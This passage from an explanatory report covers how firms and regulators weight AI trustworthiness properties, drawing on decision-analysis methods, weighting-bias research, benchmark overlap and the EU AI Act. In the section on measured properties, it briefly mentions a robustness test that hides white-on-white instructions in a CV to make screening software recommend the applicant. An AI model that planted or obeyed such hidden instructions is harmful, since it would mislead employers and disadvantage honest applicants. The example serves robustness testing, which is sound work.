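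The Fraunhofer catalog handles this tool best. The assessor would probably rate data protection high, because the tool can access salary records, medical notes and trade secrets, and must rate reliability at least medium. The fairness rating is debatable. The tool processes personal data, so it doesn't match the catalog's example of an application that can skip fairness, but a poor search result does little harm to the employee who gets it. If the assessor rates fairness low, A still beats B on every property tested. But C scores 90 on privacy against A's 80, so the firm has to decide whether gaining 10 points on privacy is worth losing 30 on reliability and 35 on robustness.

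The minimum grades a tool must meet depend on its class. Document search would not be assessed in class 0, just as under the Act, and would need only an E for privacy in class 1. The regulator could raise the privacy minimum for all of class 1, which would burden harmless search tools for no reason, or move document search to class 2, which would also tighten the requirements on accountability and fairness. A single class per use can't reflect that a tool is dangerous for privacy but harmless in every other respect.

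A fixed bundle, however, can catch a harmful property that nobody thought to rate, because the provider must check everything on the list. This is more useful for a new kind of product than for the two tools in this example, which are simple enough for an assessor to see which properties matter. A scheme could combine the two approaches by requiring a short basic test of every property and using separate ratings to decide which ones need more testing.

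### Named properties and measured properties

A property can be on the list and still go largely unmeasured. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness but specifies no numerical threshold or test. One provider of screening software might add spelling mistakes to CVs and check that the ranking hardly changes. Another might hide instructions to recommend the applicant in white text on a white background. Both could report a robustness result, but a buyer would learn very little by comparing them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both properties.

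The same test can also fall under different headings. The AI Act puts adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, under cybersecurity, while the Fraunhofer catalog puts them under the robustness part of reliability. A firm could report a test that uses them under either heading, and an assessor comparing the headings of two reports might see a difference in coverage that doesn't exist.

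The EU intends harmonised standards to fill much of this gap. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A provider could then follow a published method instead of defending its own interpretation of "appropriate".

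In October 2026 the quality management standard was still the only one published, according to the European Parliament, and the rest were in development. It covers how a provider organises its work, which is a duty under Article 17, so it doesn't specify how to measure accuracy, robustness or bias. Under Article 15, the Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but there is no deadline. The high-risk rules for tools like the firm's apply from 2 December 2027, so the standards bodies have about a year to finish if providers are to have any time to use the standards before then.

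In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a rule for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), which covers products with digital elements. If such a system meets certain conditions in that regulation, it also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the provider doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. How thoroughly anyone tests for AI-specific attacks, such as corrupted training data, may therefore depend on how assessors apply the Cyber Resilience Act.

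The other two designs have the same problem. The Fraunhofer catalog suggests metrics but leaves the choice to the assessor, so two careful assessors could measure different things under the same heading. VDE's tree is more definite, since every grade must be based on something observable. But an observable can be a fact about paperwork as easily as a test result, so a developer with excellent documentation might earn a better grade than one with a better product.

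### Complete and non-redundant criteria

MCDA offers a way to judge such lists. It requires a set of criteria to be complete, so that it includes everything that matters to the decision, because otherwise an option can win when nobody looked at its weakness. The set must also not be redundant, because if the same concern appears twice under different names, the total counts it more than once.

The firm's table weights all four properties equally, so if the reliability and robustness tests overlap, one behaviour could account for half of the total. The Fraunhofer catalog also allows some overlap. Five of its six dimensions have a risk area on changes over time, and a developer may cite the same documentation in several places. That is sensible for paperwork, but an assessor who scored each risk area and added up the scores would count good monitoring five times.

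Completeness is harder to check, because the results don't show that a criterion is missing. Article 9 is a partial safeguard, since it requires the provider to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights whether or not another article names them. VDE's five values include no such requirement. The Fraunhofer catalog warns that its list of risks isn't exhaustive and that developers and assessors must look for others.

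### How many things a benchmark suite measures

Developers often fill in the columns with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. Mock and colleagues explain that developers use benchmarks in place of targeted tests partly because nobody can systematically describe all the inputs a foundation model might receive. Twelve benchmarks that all reward the same ability cover little more than one would, even though a long list looks like broad coverage.

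In June 2026, the independent researcher Jason Wang tried to count how many different things such suites measure. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, starts from the correlations between benchmarks, which show how closely models' scores on one follow their scores on another. From these he calculates the suite's effective dimensionality, d:

d = k² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²)

Here k is the number of benchmarks, and the λs are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which show how much of the variation in scores lies along each independent direction. The denominator equals the sum of the squared correlations in the matrix, including each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself. For two benchmarks with correlation r, this gives d = 4 / (2 + 2r²), so d is 2 if they are uncorrelated, about 1.1 if their correlation is 0.9, and 1 if they are perfectly correlated.

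Wang applied the formula to three leaderboards, first with all the models and then with only the half that had the highest average scores:

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks | d, all models | d, top half | Models in top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM v2 | 6 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 229 |
| Extended suite | 12 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 148 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 19 |

Across all the models, the main difference is that large, capable models do better than small ones at nearly everything. In the top half, this difference shrinks and others become visible, so d rises to between 2.86 and 4.80. For a more varied collection of 31 benchmarks, including coding, writing and agent tasks, d was only 7.12 across 49 models.

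The overlap affects rankings too. Wang randomly split the extended suite's twelve benchmarks into two halves 500 times and compared the rankings from each half. In 92 per cent of the trials, the two halves ranked different models first. The leading models had nearly equal scores, so small differences were enough to reorder them. The result still suggests that a firm choosing among close competitors could get a different winner from an equally respectable set of tests.

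The three leaderboards differ in how strong their evidence is. The extended suite contains all six benchmarks from Open LLM v2, so these two results partly repeat each other. LiveBench has only 19 models in its top half, few enough that even unrelated benchmarks show some correlation by chance. Squared chance correlations average 1/18 for 19 models, so seven independent benchmarks would have a d of about 5.25. LiveBench's d of 4.74 is only a little below that. The same calculation gives about 11.2 for the extended suite, so its d of 4.80 is good evidence that its benchmarks overlap.

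Wang also estimates how much the benchmarks miss, using much stronger assumptions. He treats a model's abilities as a convex shape, one without dents or holes, in a space with many dimensions, and each benchmark as a measurement of the shape's width in one direction. Under these assumptions, two models with matching scores could differ by 26 to 385 times the gap between the top two models, depending on the leaderboard. Wang argues that allowing dents would only increase the possible difference. There is no strong reason to think that abilities form a shape of this kind, but the count of independent directions doesn't depend on that assumption.

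The biggest limit for the properties that risk tiers require is that the main suite has no safety benchmarks. The three leaderboards mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions, so the results don't show whether tests of fairness, privacy and security overlap with each other or with general ability. Wang expects safety benchmarks to fit his model less well. An assessor could apply the formula to them, but would need scores from many more than three models.

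Even then, a low d wouldn't be a reason to delete columns. Across models A, B and C, the correlation between reliability and robustness is almost exactly 1, and the correlation between reliability and fairness is −0.95. The formula squares the correlations, so both pairs look redundant. Reliability and robustness rank the three models in the same order, so the firm could probably merge them. Fairness falls as reliability rises, so the firm could predict it from the reliability score, but it matters just as much to applicants. Dropping fairness would remove the only column in which B beats A.

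## How weights are elicited and what distorts them

If the firm keeps the fairness column, it still has to decide how much fairness should count. Analysts elicit weights by asking someone questions and calculating the weights from the answers. The same person's answers can imply different weights depending on the question, and this can change the winner when models score as closely as A, B and C.

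### Weights as exchange rates

If you ask a recruiter how important fairness is, she will probably say it's very important. You can't turn this answer into a weight without knowing how much the models differ in fairness. If they all scored between 80 and 82, she could reasonably choose based on reliability, however strongly she felt about discrimination. If their scores ranged from 10 to 95, she would probably want fairness to count for much more.

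The theory behind additive scores, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, ties each weight to a range. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, describe a weight as the relative importance of improving one attribute (their term for a property) from its worst level to its best. *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting* (1980) states that weights have to be proportional to the value of one more point on each scale. If fairness has a weight of 0.40 and reliability 0.25, one point of fairness is worth 1.6 points of reliability. Someone who would refuse that exchange has given the wrong weights, even if both numbers felt right at the time.

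### Swing weighting and trade-offs

Swing weighting makes the range part of the question. The firm imagines a model that scores 0 on all four properties and picks the property it would most like to raise to 100. That improvement gets 100 points. The firm then picks the next most valuable improvement, scores it relative to the first, and carries on until every property has points. Dividing each property's points by the total gives its weight. For applicant screening, the answers might be these:

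| Improvement from 0 to 100 | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 100 | 0.40 |
| Reliability | 62.5 | 0.25 |
| Privacy | 50 | 0.20 |
| Robustness | 37.5 | 0.15 |
| Total | 250 | 1.00 |

With these weights, C scores 74.5, B 73.25 and A 67.25. Compared with B, C gains 4 points on fairness and 4 on privacy, but loses 3.75 on reliability and 3 on robustness. C leads by only 1.25 points, so an error in the weights could change which option comes first. B would come first if the firm raised the weight on reliability from 62.5 to more than about 83, and A would come first if it cut the weight on fairness from 100 to less than about 57.

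The imaginary starting point can distort the weights. A tool with a reliability of 0 is useless, so making it perfectly fair may seem worth nothing. The firm could instead start from a barely acceptable model, as long as it then adjusted the weights to fit the full scales.

Keeney and Raiffa's own method, the trade-off procedure, asks about an exchange directly. The firm compares two imaginary models. One scores 100 for reliability and 0 for everything else, and the other scores x for fairness and 0 for everything else. The firm changes x until it has no preference between them, which gives

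fairness weight × x = reliability weight × 100.

With the weights above, x is 62.5, the same number reliability received in swing weighting. A firm with settled preferences would give the same answer with both methods.

The weights derived from people's answers depend on which attribute they use as the yardstick. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, asked 336 people to trade off a flat's rent, its distance from work and its distance from the shops. When participants measured everything against the attribute they considered most important, the middle attribute got an average weight of 0.272, compared with 0.331 when they measured against the least important one. The likely cause is anchoring, in which people start from the worst level and don't move far enough from it.

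Combining the two sets of answers gave the middle attribute a weight of 0.299, which Sun and colleagues consider a reduction in bias. But a method that fits both sets will almost always produce a weight between the two that they give separately, and nobody knows the participants' true weights. The result is a good reason to ask the question in both directions, but only weak evidence that 0.299 is right.

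### Pairwise comparisons

In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty described in a 1980 book, respondents compare criteria two at a time, judging which is more important and by how much. They answer with whole numbers from 1 to 9, each of which has a verbal label. Suppose the firm compares only three properties and says that fairness is twice as important as reliability and four times as important as privacy, and that reliability is twice as important as privacy. These answers are consistent because 2 × 2 = 4. They give fairness, reliability and privacy weights in the proportion 4 : 2 : 1, or 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143.

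Now suppose the firm says that reliability is four times as important as privacy and leaves its other answers unchanged. Fairness is twice as important as reliability, so it should be 2 × 4 = 8 times as important as privacy, but the firm has said 4. AHP reconciles such inconsistent answers by putting the ratios in a matrix and calculating its principal eigenvector, a set of weights that keep the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. For three criteria, one can instead multiply the ratios in each row, take the cube root of each product, and divide each root by the sum of the three.

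| | Fairness | Reliability | Privacy | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.547 |
| Reliability | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.345 |
| Privacy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.109 |

The constant, λ, equals the number of criteria, n, when the answers agree perfectly and is larger when they don't. Here it is about 3.054. The consistency index is (λ − n) / (n − 1), or 0.027 here. Analysts divide this by the average index of matrices filled in at random, roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for three criteria, to get a consistency ratio of about 0.05. By convention, a ratio of up to 0.10 is acceptable.

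So the second set of answers passes, even though the new weights match none of the firm's three answers. For instance, they make fairness about 1.6 times as important as reliability, when the firm said 2. The test can't show which answer was a mistake or whether the firm thought about the question. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment, 36 of 373 people were perfectly consistent in a check on the trade-off procedure, and all 36 had rated every attribute as equally important.

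AHP's more serious weakness is that its questions usually leave out the ranges, as Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, point out. The firm could achieve a consistency ratio of 0 while answering about the importance of fairness in general. (AHP's best-known problem, rank reversal, comes from how it scores the options.)

The weights also depend on the number that the scale assigns to each phrase. On Saaty's scale, "strongly more important" means a ratio of 5, while on an alternative "balanced" scale it means 2.33. With two criteria, the first ratio gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17, and the second gives 0.70 and 0.30. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some participants one scale and some the other, and both groups used the phrases with broadly similar frequency. They concluded that people choose the words without considering the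 numbers. The choice of AHP software therefore affects how far apart the weights are, and the assessor may not realize it.

### Insensitivity to range

Researchers test whether people understand weights as exchange rates by changing a criterion's range, the gap between its best and worst options, and asking for the weights again. If the range halves, the criterion's weight should halve relative to the others, assuming each unit is worth the same. A range sensitivity index measures how far people adjust. It is 0 if they don't change the weights and 1 if they adjust them fully.

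People usually adjust weights much too little when attribute ranges change. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested asking people directly for ratios between weights and inferring the weights by regression. Both methods produced too little adjustment, and the direct method did worse. According to Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, the index of adjustment in von Nitzsch and Weber's study ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

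Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three methods in two experiments. According to Monat, the index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs. Fischer proposed that people take ranges into account to the extent that the question makes them compare gains on one attribute with gains on another. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (2013) reports a later experiment that supports this explanation, in which AHP and direct ratios were significantly less sensitive to range than swing weighting and trade-offs.

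Some of this apparent error may be reasonable. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights because an experimenter has added an odd option. Beattie and Baron's six experiments in 1991, which Monat also reviews, are consistent with this. Range made no difference in five of them, but it did in the sixth, which used deliberately unfamiliar scales so that participants had no range of their own in mind. Most recruiters are unfamiliar with fairness scores out of 100, so they may pay more attention to a stated range than these averages suggest.

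Whatever the cause, the result can be a bad choice. In Monat's example, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. A local scale stretches this $200 difference to the full 0 to 10, so the cheapest car wins with 7.0 although it is worst or joint worst on everything else. The middle one gets 4.1 and the most expensive 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, apparently a slip). After a full correction for range, price has a weight of only 0.179 and the most expensive car wins easily. With an index of 0.62, the value Fischer found for swing weighting, price's weight falls only to 0.507 and the cheapest car still beats the most expensive, by 5.07 to 4.94.

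The firm would make the buyer's mistake if it switched to local scales and kept its weights. The three models' privacy scores span 20 points and their fairness scores 45, so stretching both ranges to 100 magnifies privacy differences more than twice as much. One original point of privacy would then add 1.0 to the total and one point of fairness only 0.89, although the firm wanted privacy to count half as much. C would still win, but it would lead B by about 7.8 points, compared with 3.6 if the firm adjusted its weights to the new ranges. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* warns more generally that if the weights stay the same, the ranking can depend on the choice of scoring scale, including in AHP.

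Monat proposes using global scales with ordinary importance weights, because people seem to think in global terms anyway. He doubts that swing weights belong on global scales, since the combination appears to correct for range twice. That doubt seems misplaced if the swing question uses the same 0 and 100 as the scores, as the firm's does. It would be justified if the firm asked about the swing from the worst to the best of its three models and applied the resulting weights to global scores.

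Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, recommend stating the ranges, using swing weighting or trade-offs, and cross-checking with a second method. Stating the ranges alone may not be enough. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen showed them to only some AHP users and found no difference, though all the participants had seen the ranges earlier in the experiment.

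### Splitting a property

A property can also gain weight because someone has described it in more detail. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers had split into three, four, five or six attributes in total. Objectives received significantly more weight when they were split into more attributes. This splitting bias appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred weights from judgments of whole options.

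Splitting a property into parts could change the firm's choice. Suppose the firm divides reliability into accuracy and consistency over time. Together they should get 62.5 points, but the firm might well give accuracy 60 and consistency 50, because each seems at least half as important as fairness. Reliability's share of the total weight would rise from 25 to 37 per cent. If each model scored the same on both parts as it did on reliability, B would beat C by about 1.3 points, even though the firm's views had not changed.

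Legal lists may have a similar effect. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately and doesn't mention fairness. An assessor who weighted the Act's headings one by one would probably give technical performance a larger share than one who grouped all three under a single heading.

Pöyhönen and colleagues (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, trace the bias to two causes. People's answers mostly reflect how they rank the attributes, and only partly how strong their preferences are. Analysts then scale the weights to add up to 1. Someone who habitually gives 100 to the top attribute, 80 to the next and 50 to the third will give a concern more total points when it is split into more attributes.

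One remedy is to weight the main headings first and then divide each heading's weight among its parts, but this can cause the opposite problem. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 environmental and energy decisions, nearly all of which seem to have used this method. They took 103 sets of weights from the cases with branches of unequal size. In 71 per cent of these, the average item in the smallest branch had more weight than the average item in the largest, a pattern they call asymmetry bias. In about a third, the branches had similar total weights however many items they contained. The study couldn't observe people's true preferences, so the weights may still have reflected them. But an assessor who gave the six dimensions of the Fraunhofer catalog similar weights would make a risk area count for less just because its dimension contained many others.

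Telling people about splitting bias doesn't reliably prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with local residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river. Marttunen and colleagues report that the bias still appeared and that some students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise.

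Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, try to correct weights after people have stated them. They assume that people start by dividing the weight equally within each branch and then adjust too little. If the firm's table gives its true preferences but the firm had moved only halfway towards them from equal weights, it would have stated 0.325 for fairness, 0.25 for reliability, 0.225 for privacy and 0.20 for robustness. With those weights, B and C would tie at 72.875.

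This kind of correction assumes that people tend to make their weights too equal, and the evidence for that is mixed. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list this tendency among the biases that are hard to correct. But in the real decisions that Marttunen and colleagues studied, the lowest weight for a main heading averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only about 5 per cent of the sets of weights were close to equal. Correcting people who don't have the bias would exaggerate their preferences.

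### Disagreement between methods

In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (1982), Schoemaker and Waid had 70 people use five methods and found that the weights differed systematically. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (2001) ran a larger comparison online with 407 participants, mostly students. Each participant named three jobs or careers they were considering, chose two to five attributes, and weighted them by five methods in random order. Each used one of four versions of AHP. The table shows the ratio of the weight people gave their most important attribute to the weight they gave their second, with the range of averages across the groups.

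| Method | Average ratio, first to second attribute |
|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.23 to 1.45 |
| Direct weighting (any numbers) | 1.31 to 1.62 |
| Trade-offs | 1.36 to 1.56 |
| SMART (least important attribute gets 10 points) | 1.46 to 1.83 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17 to 2.44 |
| AHP, 1-to-9 scale | 3.76 to 3.93 |

Swing weighting, direct weighting and trade-offs gave similar ratios, but AHP on its original scale made the top attribute look more than twice as dominant. This is partly because people use only a few round numbers. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of participants gave only multiples of ten, so the firm's 62.5 points for reliability would be unusual.

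All five methods put the same job first for 69 per cent of participants and gave the same complete ranking for 56 per cent. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that practitioners can use whichever method they like, but should check the results with another. That agreement isn't very reassuring for a choice as close as the firm's, since some participants probably had one clearly better option. Direct weighting matched swing weighting in this experiment, but that doesn't make it equally good, because Fischer found it far less sensitive to a change of range. If a second method puts B first, the firm has learned that its preferences don't clearly separate B from C.

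### Weights from several people

So far the firm has answered with one voice. Suppose instead that a representative of job applicants and the firm's recruitment manager each provide weights:

| Weights from | Fairness | Reliability | Privacy | Robustness | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' representative | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 58.0 | 73.75 | 78.5 |
| Recruitment manager | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 82.25 | 72.75 | 62.0 |
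| Average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.125 | 0.225 | 70.1 | 73.25 | 70.25 |

Averaging puts B first as a compromise, since it is the second choice of both, but this result depends on who is on the panel. If a second manager with the same views joined, the averages would be 74.2 for A, 73.1 for B and 67.5 for C, and A would win. Marttunen and colleagues mention that analysts sometimes deliberately weight participants by their power in the decision, and the choice of panel can have the same effect without anyone having to justify it.

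Averages also hide how people disagree. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) show in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* that averages over large groups tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. With equal weights, A gets 73.75, B 72.5 and C 71.25, which reverses the order under the firm's swing weights. A large, divided panel could therefore recommend A because its members' strong views on fairness, privacy and reliability had cancelled out.

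The parties could bargain over the model instead. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would have if talks failed. Suppose the totals in the table are each side's utilities, and failed talks are worth 60 to both. The applicants' representative would reject A, which is worth only 58 to her. B's product is 13.75 × 12.75, or about 175, and C's is 18.5 × 2 = 37, so they agree on B. But if failed talks would leave the applicants with something worth only 20, A's product is 38 × 22.25, or about 846, against 685 for B, so they agree on A. Applicants who can't refuse the tool are in a weak position even if everyone bargains in good faith. But unlike averaging, bargaining can produce new options, such as using A but having a person review every rejection.

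The third approach is to report each party's results separately. This would show that the firm's two parties disagree about A and C but both find B tolerable. It would also show when a disagreement doesn't matter because everyone's weights lead to the same model. In practice, analysts often merge the views first. Across the 61 decisions that Marttunen and colleagues examined, analysts reported individuals' weights in 12, averages for groups with similar views in 27 and one average for everybody in 20.

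None of these methods determines who has the authority to set the weights. The UK government's guide leaves the weights to "decision stakeholders", but somebody has to choose those stakeholders. Under the AI Act, the legislator sets requirements that nobody may trade away, and authorities can act against a provider that breaks them. The Act sets no weights for anything above those requirements, so the choice falls to the provider, or to the firm buying the tool when it compares vendors. A regulator that disagrees with a provider's weights can do little unless the system also fails a requirement. Articles 9 to 15 don't give applicants a say in the weights, although discrimination and data protection law may give them grounds to challenge the result.

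This leaves an organisation with a stake in the result to set the weights. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt consider all biases that come from wanting a particular result hard to correct, and suggest using several experts with different points of view. A provider that had already built its tool on A could make A come first by cutting the weight on fairness from 0.40 to below about 0.28 and keeping the other weights in proportion, and it could defend 0.27 as easily as 0.40. Recording the weights before anyone sees the scores would make this adjustment harder, and publishing them would let applicants' groups recalculate the ranking with their own weights.

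## Weights that change with the context of use

Weights that suit one use can be wrong for another. The firm set its weights with applicant screening in mind, where an unfair model can keep someone from getting a job. If it kept those weights for document search, it would choose C over A and lose 30 points of reliability, mostly for a gain in fairness that few employees would notice.

NIST says trustworthy AI requires "balancing each of these characteristics based on the AI system's context ...", but doesn't specify the balance. Analysis can show that two properties conflict, and how badly, but the choice between them depends on the values involved. NIST asks organisations to make that choice openly and in a way they can justify. A firm that follows this advice needs weights for each use and a reason for any difference between them.

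### Stakes and values

Weights for two uses may differ because the stakes differ or because the people setting the weights have different values. When the same people set both, the difference should come from the stakes. A weight reflects how much harm one more point on a scale prevents and how bad that harm is. One more point of fairness might spare several people a wrongful rejection in screening, but only spare a few employees a second search in document search. Someone who cares equally about fairness in both uses should still give it less weight in document search.

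Higher stakes don't always change the weights. If the firm screened ten times as many applicants, unfairness and unreliability would each harm about ten times as many people, so their relative weights would stay roughly the same. Weights change only when the stakes rise more for some properties than for others, which is one reason a risk tier can't determine them. Marking exams and screening applicants are both high-risk under the EU AI Act, but a privacy failure is probably worse in a tool that reads CVs than in one that marks algebra.

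A change in procedure can also change how much harm a failure does. Suppose the firm lets rejected applicants ask for a human review, and finds that this undoes half the harm from unfair rejections without affecting the other properties. Each point on the fairness score now prevents half as much harm, so the weight for fairness drops from 0.40 to 0.20. The four weights then add up to 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives 0.25 for fairness, 0.31 for reliability, 0.25 for privacy and 0.19 for robustness. A now scores 74.1, B 72.8 and C 71.9. The review procedure has reversed the ranking, although the firm's view of fairness is the same. The firm would need good evidence that reviews undo half the harm, since applicants who never learn why they were rejected are unlikely to ask for one.

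The scales may differ too, because each use needs its own fairness test and a range of 0 to 100 can cover very different amounts of harm. For document search, the test might compare how well the tool answers questions from native and non-native speakers. Even the worst result on that test could mean less harm than a mediocre result in hiring, so a weight of 0.40 copied from one test to the other would not mean the same thing.

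A difference in values is harder to settle. The applicants' representative gave fairness a weight of 0.60 and the recruitment manager gave it 0.10, for the same tool and the same scales. Better data on wrongful rejections might narrow that gap, but the two could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much a wrongful rejection matters, and then someone with authority has to decide. An assessor who justifies new weights by "context" should therefore say which facts about the use have changed, because if none have, the new weights reflect someone's preferences.

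### Twelve frameworks and no contextual weights

A 2024 paper in the journal AI and Ethics compared twelve assessment frameworks and found no numerical rule that adjusts weights to the context of use. The researchers looked in an OECD database of AI policies for countries with at least five laws or other official policies on new technology, and also searched EU institutions' websites and earlier reviews. They kept only frameworks that gave some direction on how to combine different risks and came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations or AI institutes. This excluded academic proposals, companies' own schemes and bare lists of principles or questions.

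Only four of the twelve had a definite rule for combining risks:

| Rule | Used in | Role of the context |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest risk level on any dimension | The German Data Ethics Commission's pyramid and a human rights framework from the Alan Turing Institute | Affects the individual risk levels, but not the rule |
| Average the scores | VDE's description of AI systems | None, as assessors needn't state the use |
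| Add some scores and subtract others | A scored questionnaire | Adds points to the total |

Each of these rules would lead the firm to choose one model for both uses, given the scores it has. If the risk on each property is 100 minus the score, the highest risk is 60 for A, 30 for B and 50 for C, so the firm would choose B under the first rule. It would choose A under a plain average. Adding points for a sensitive context raises all three totals equally, which could push a model over a threshold but can't change the ranking.

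The frameworks that told assessors to consider context gave only high-level guidance on how to do so. The researchers attributed this to a conflict between fitting an assessment to its application and keeping it objective and affordable. A fixed formula makes results comparable but ignores how the system is used. Judging each use separately takes a lot of work, and the result depends on who does the judging.

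One proposal is for experts in ethics, law and the relevant field to write a profile for each type of use, stating how much each dimension matters, perhaps as fixed weights. An assessor could depart from the profile but would have to justify it. The technical tests would be the same for all uses. This seems the most practical way to get weights that depend on the use and not on the provider. Annex III of the AI Act already lists specific uses, so profiles for high-risk systems could start from that list. But somebody would have to write and update dozens of profiles, and the experts would still disagree about values.

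Later schemes have mostly left the gap open. De Santis and Esposito (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, link the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42005, to measurable indicators. When they tried the method on a clinical decision support system, one indicator, the time clinicians took to respond to a recommendation, exceeded acceptable limits under heavy load. They set no weights for the indicators and leave standard scoring criteria to future work.

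Two schemes concern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using tools. *AgentAudit* (2026) combines ten scores into a weighted sum. Users can change the default weights, which nobody has yet calibrated against evidence. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) gives nine dimensions equal weight to survey the market, but recommends that a company choosing a platform elicit weights for its own workload. This distinction is sensible because a survey has to serve many different uses rather than one buyer's.

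### Methods that leave the weights to users

Several methods let the weights vary but leave it to the user to find them. Confiance.ai, a French programme whose partners include Thales and Valeo, bases its method on MCDA. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues, 2023) describes how assessors arrange the relevant attributes in a tree, choose a measure for each, convert the measures to a scale from 0 (the system completely lacks the attribute) to 1 (it fully satisfies the criterion), and then combine them. The context of application determines which attributes go into the tree, and stakeholders' preferences determine the weights.

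Mattioli and colleagues doubt that a weighted sum is good enough for the last step, because it assumes that the criteria are independent. They suggest the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to each criterion and to every combination of criteria. If the reliability and robustness tests overlap, for example, the pair can get less than the sum of their separate weights. The drawback is that the number of weights grows exponentially with the number of criteria (*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, 2024). With four properties, a weighted sum needs three numbers (the fourth weight is whatever remains), and a full Choquet integral needs 14. Allowing only pairs of criteria to interact cuts this to nine, but a firm that struggles to set three numbers for screening is unlikely to set nine well for each of its uses.

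This last step was still in progress in 2023. The programme later tried another kind of aggregation. *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) bases it on an arithmetic in which taking the maximum or minimum replaces addition.

ComplAI (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) is a simpler tool for comparing conventional machine-learning models, such as those that approve loans. It calculates a "trust factor", a weighted sum of scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and the ability to cope with changing data. The user chooses which scores to include and how much each counts. De and colleagues write that a model that predicts disease needs to be more explainable and fair, while one that predicts which customers will leave can be only reasonably explainable as long as it performs very well.

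The organisation's subject experts usually set these weights, and the UK government's guide leaves this job to decision stakeholders. ComplAI's users can also build the performance score from several measures, for instance 0.3 times one plus 0.7 times another. Weights therefore apply at two levels, and a reader who sees only the final trust factor can't tell which weights were used at either.

For AI agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, start from equal weights and say when to depart from them. They measured 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of simulated customer service. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of three scores:

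- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its success
- robustness, whether it copes with faults, changed formats and reworded instructions

They report safety separately as a hard constraint. Within consistency, they average two measures of the agent's sequence of actions before combining the result with the other measures, so that the sequence doesn't get extra weight for having two measures.

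The default weights may not suit every use. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a user who needs an audit trail should value an agent that takes the same steps every time, while someone using an agent for open-ended creative work could leave that measure out. Changing the weights in this way could change which model ranks first, because smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones but tended to be less robust and less well calibrated. They also argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work, but not in a process that runs unattended. They don't give numbers for any of this, so a company would still have to work out its own.

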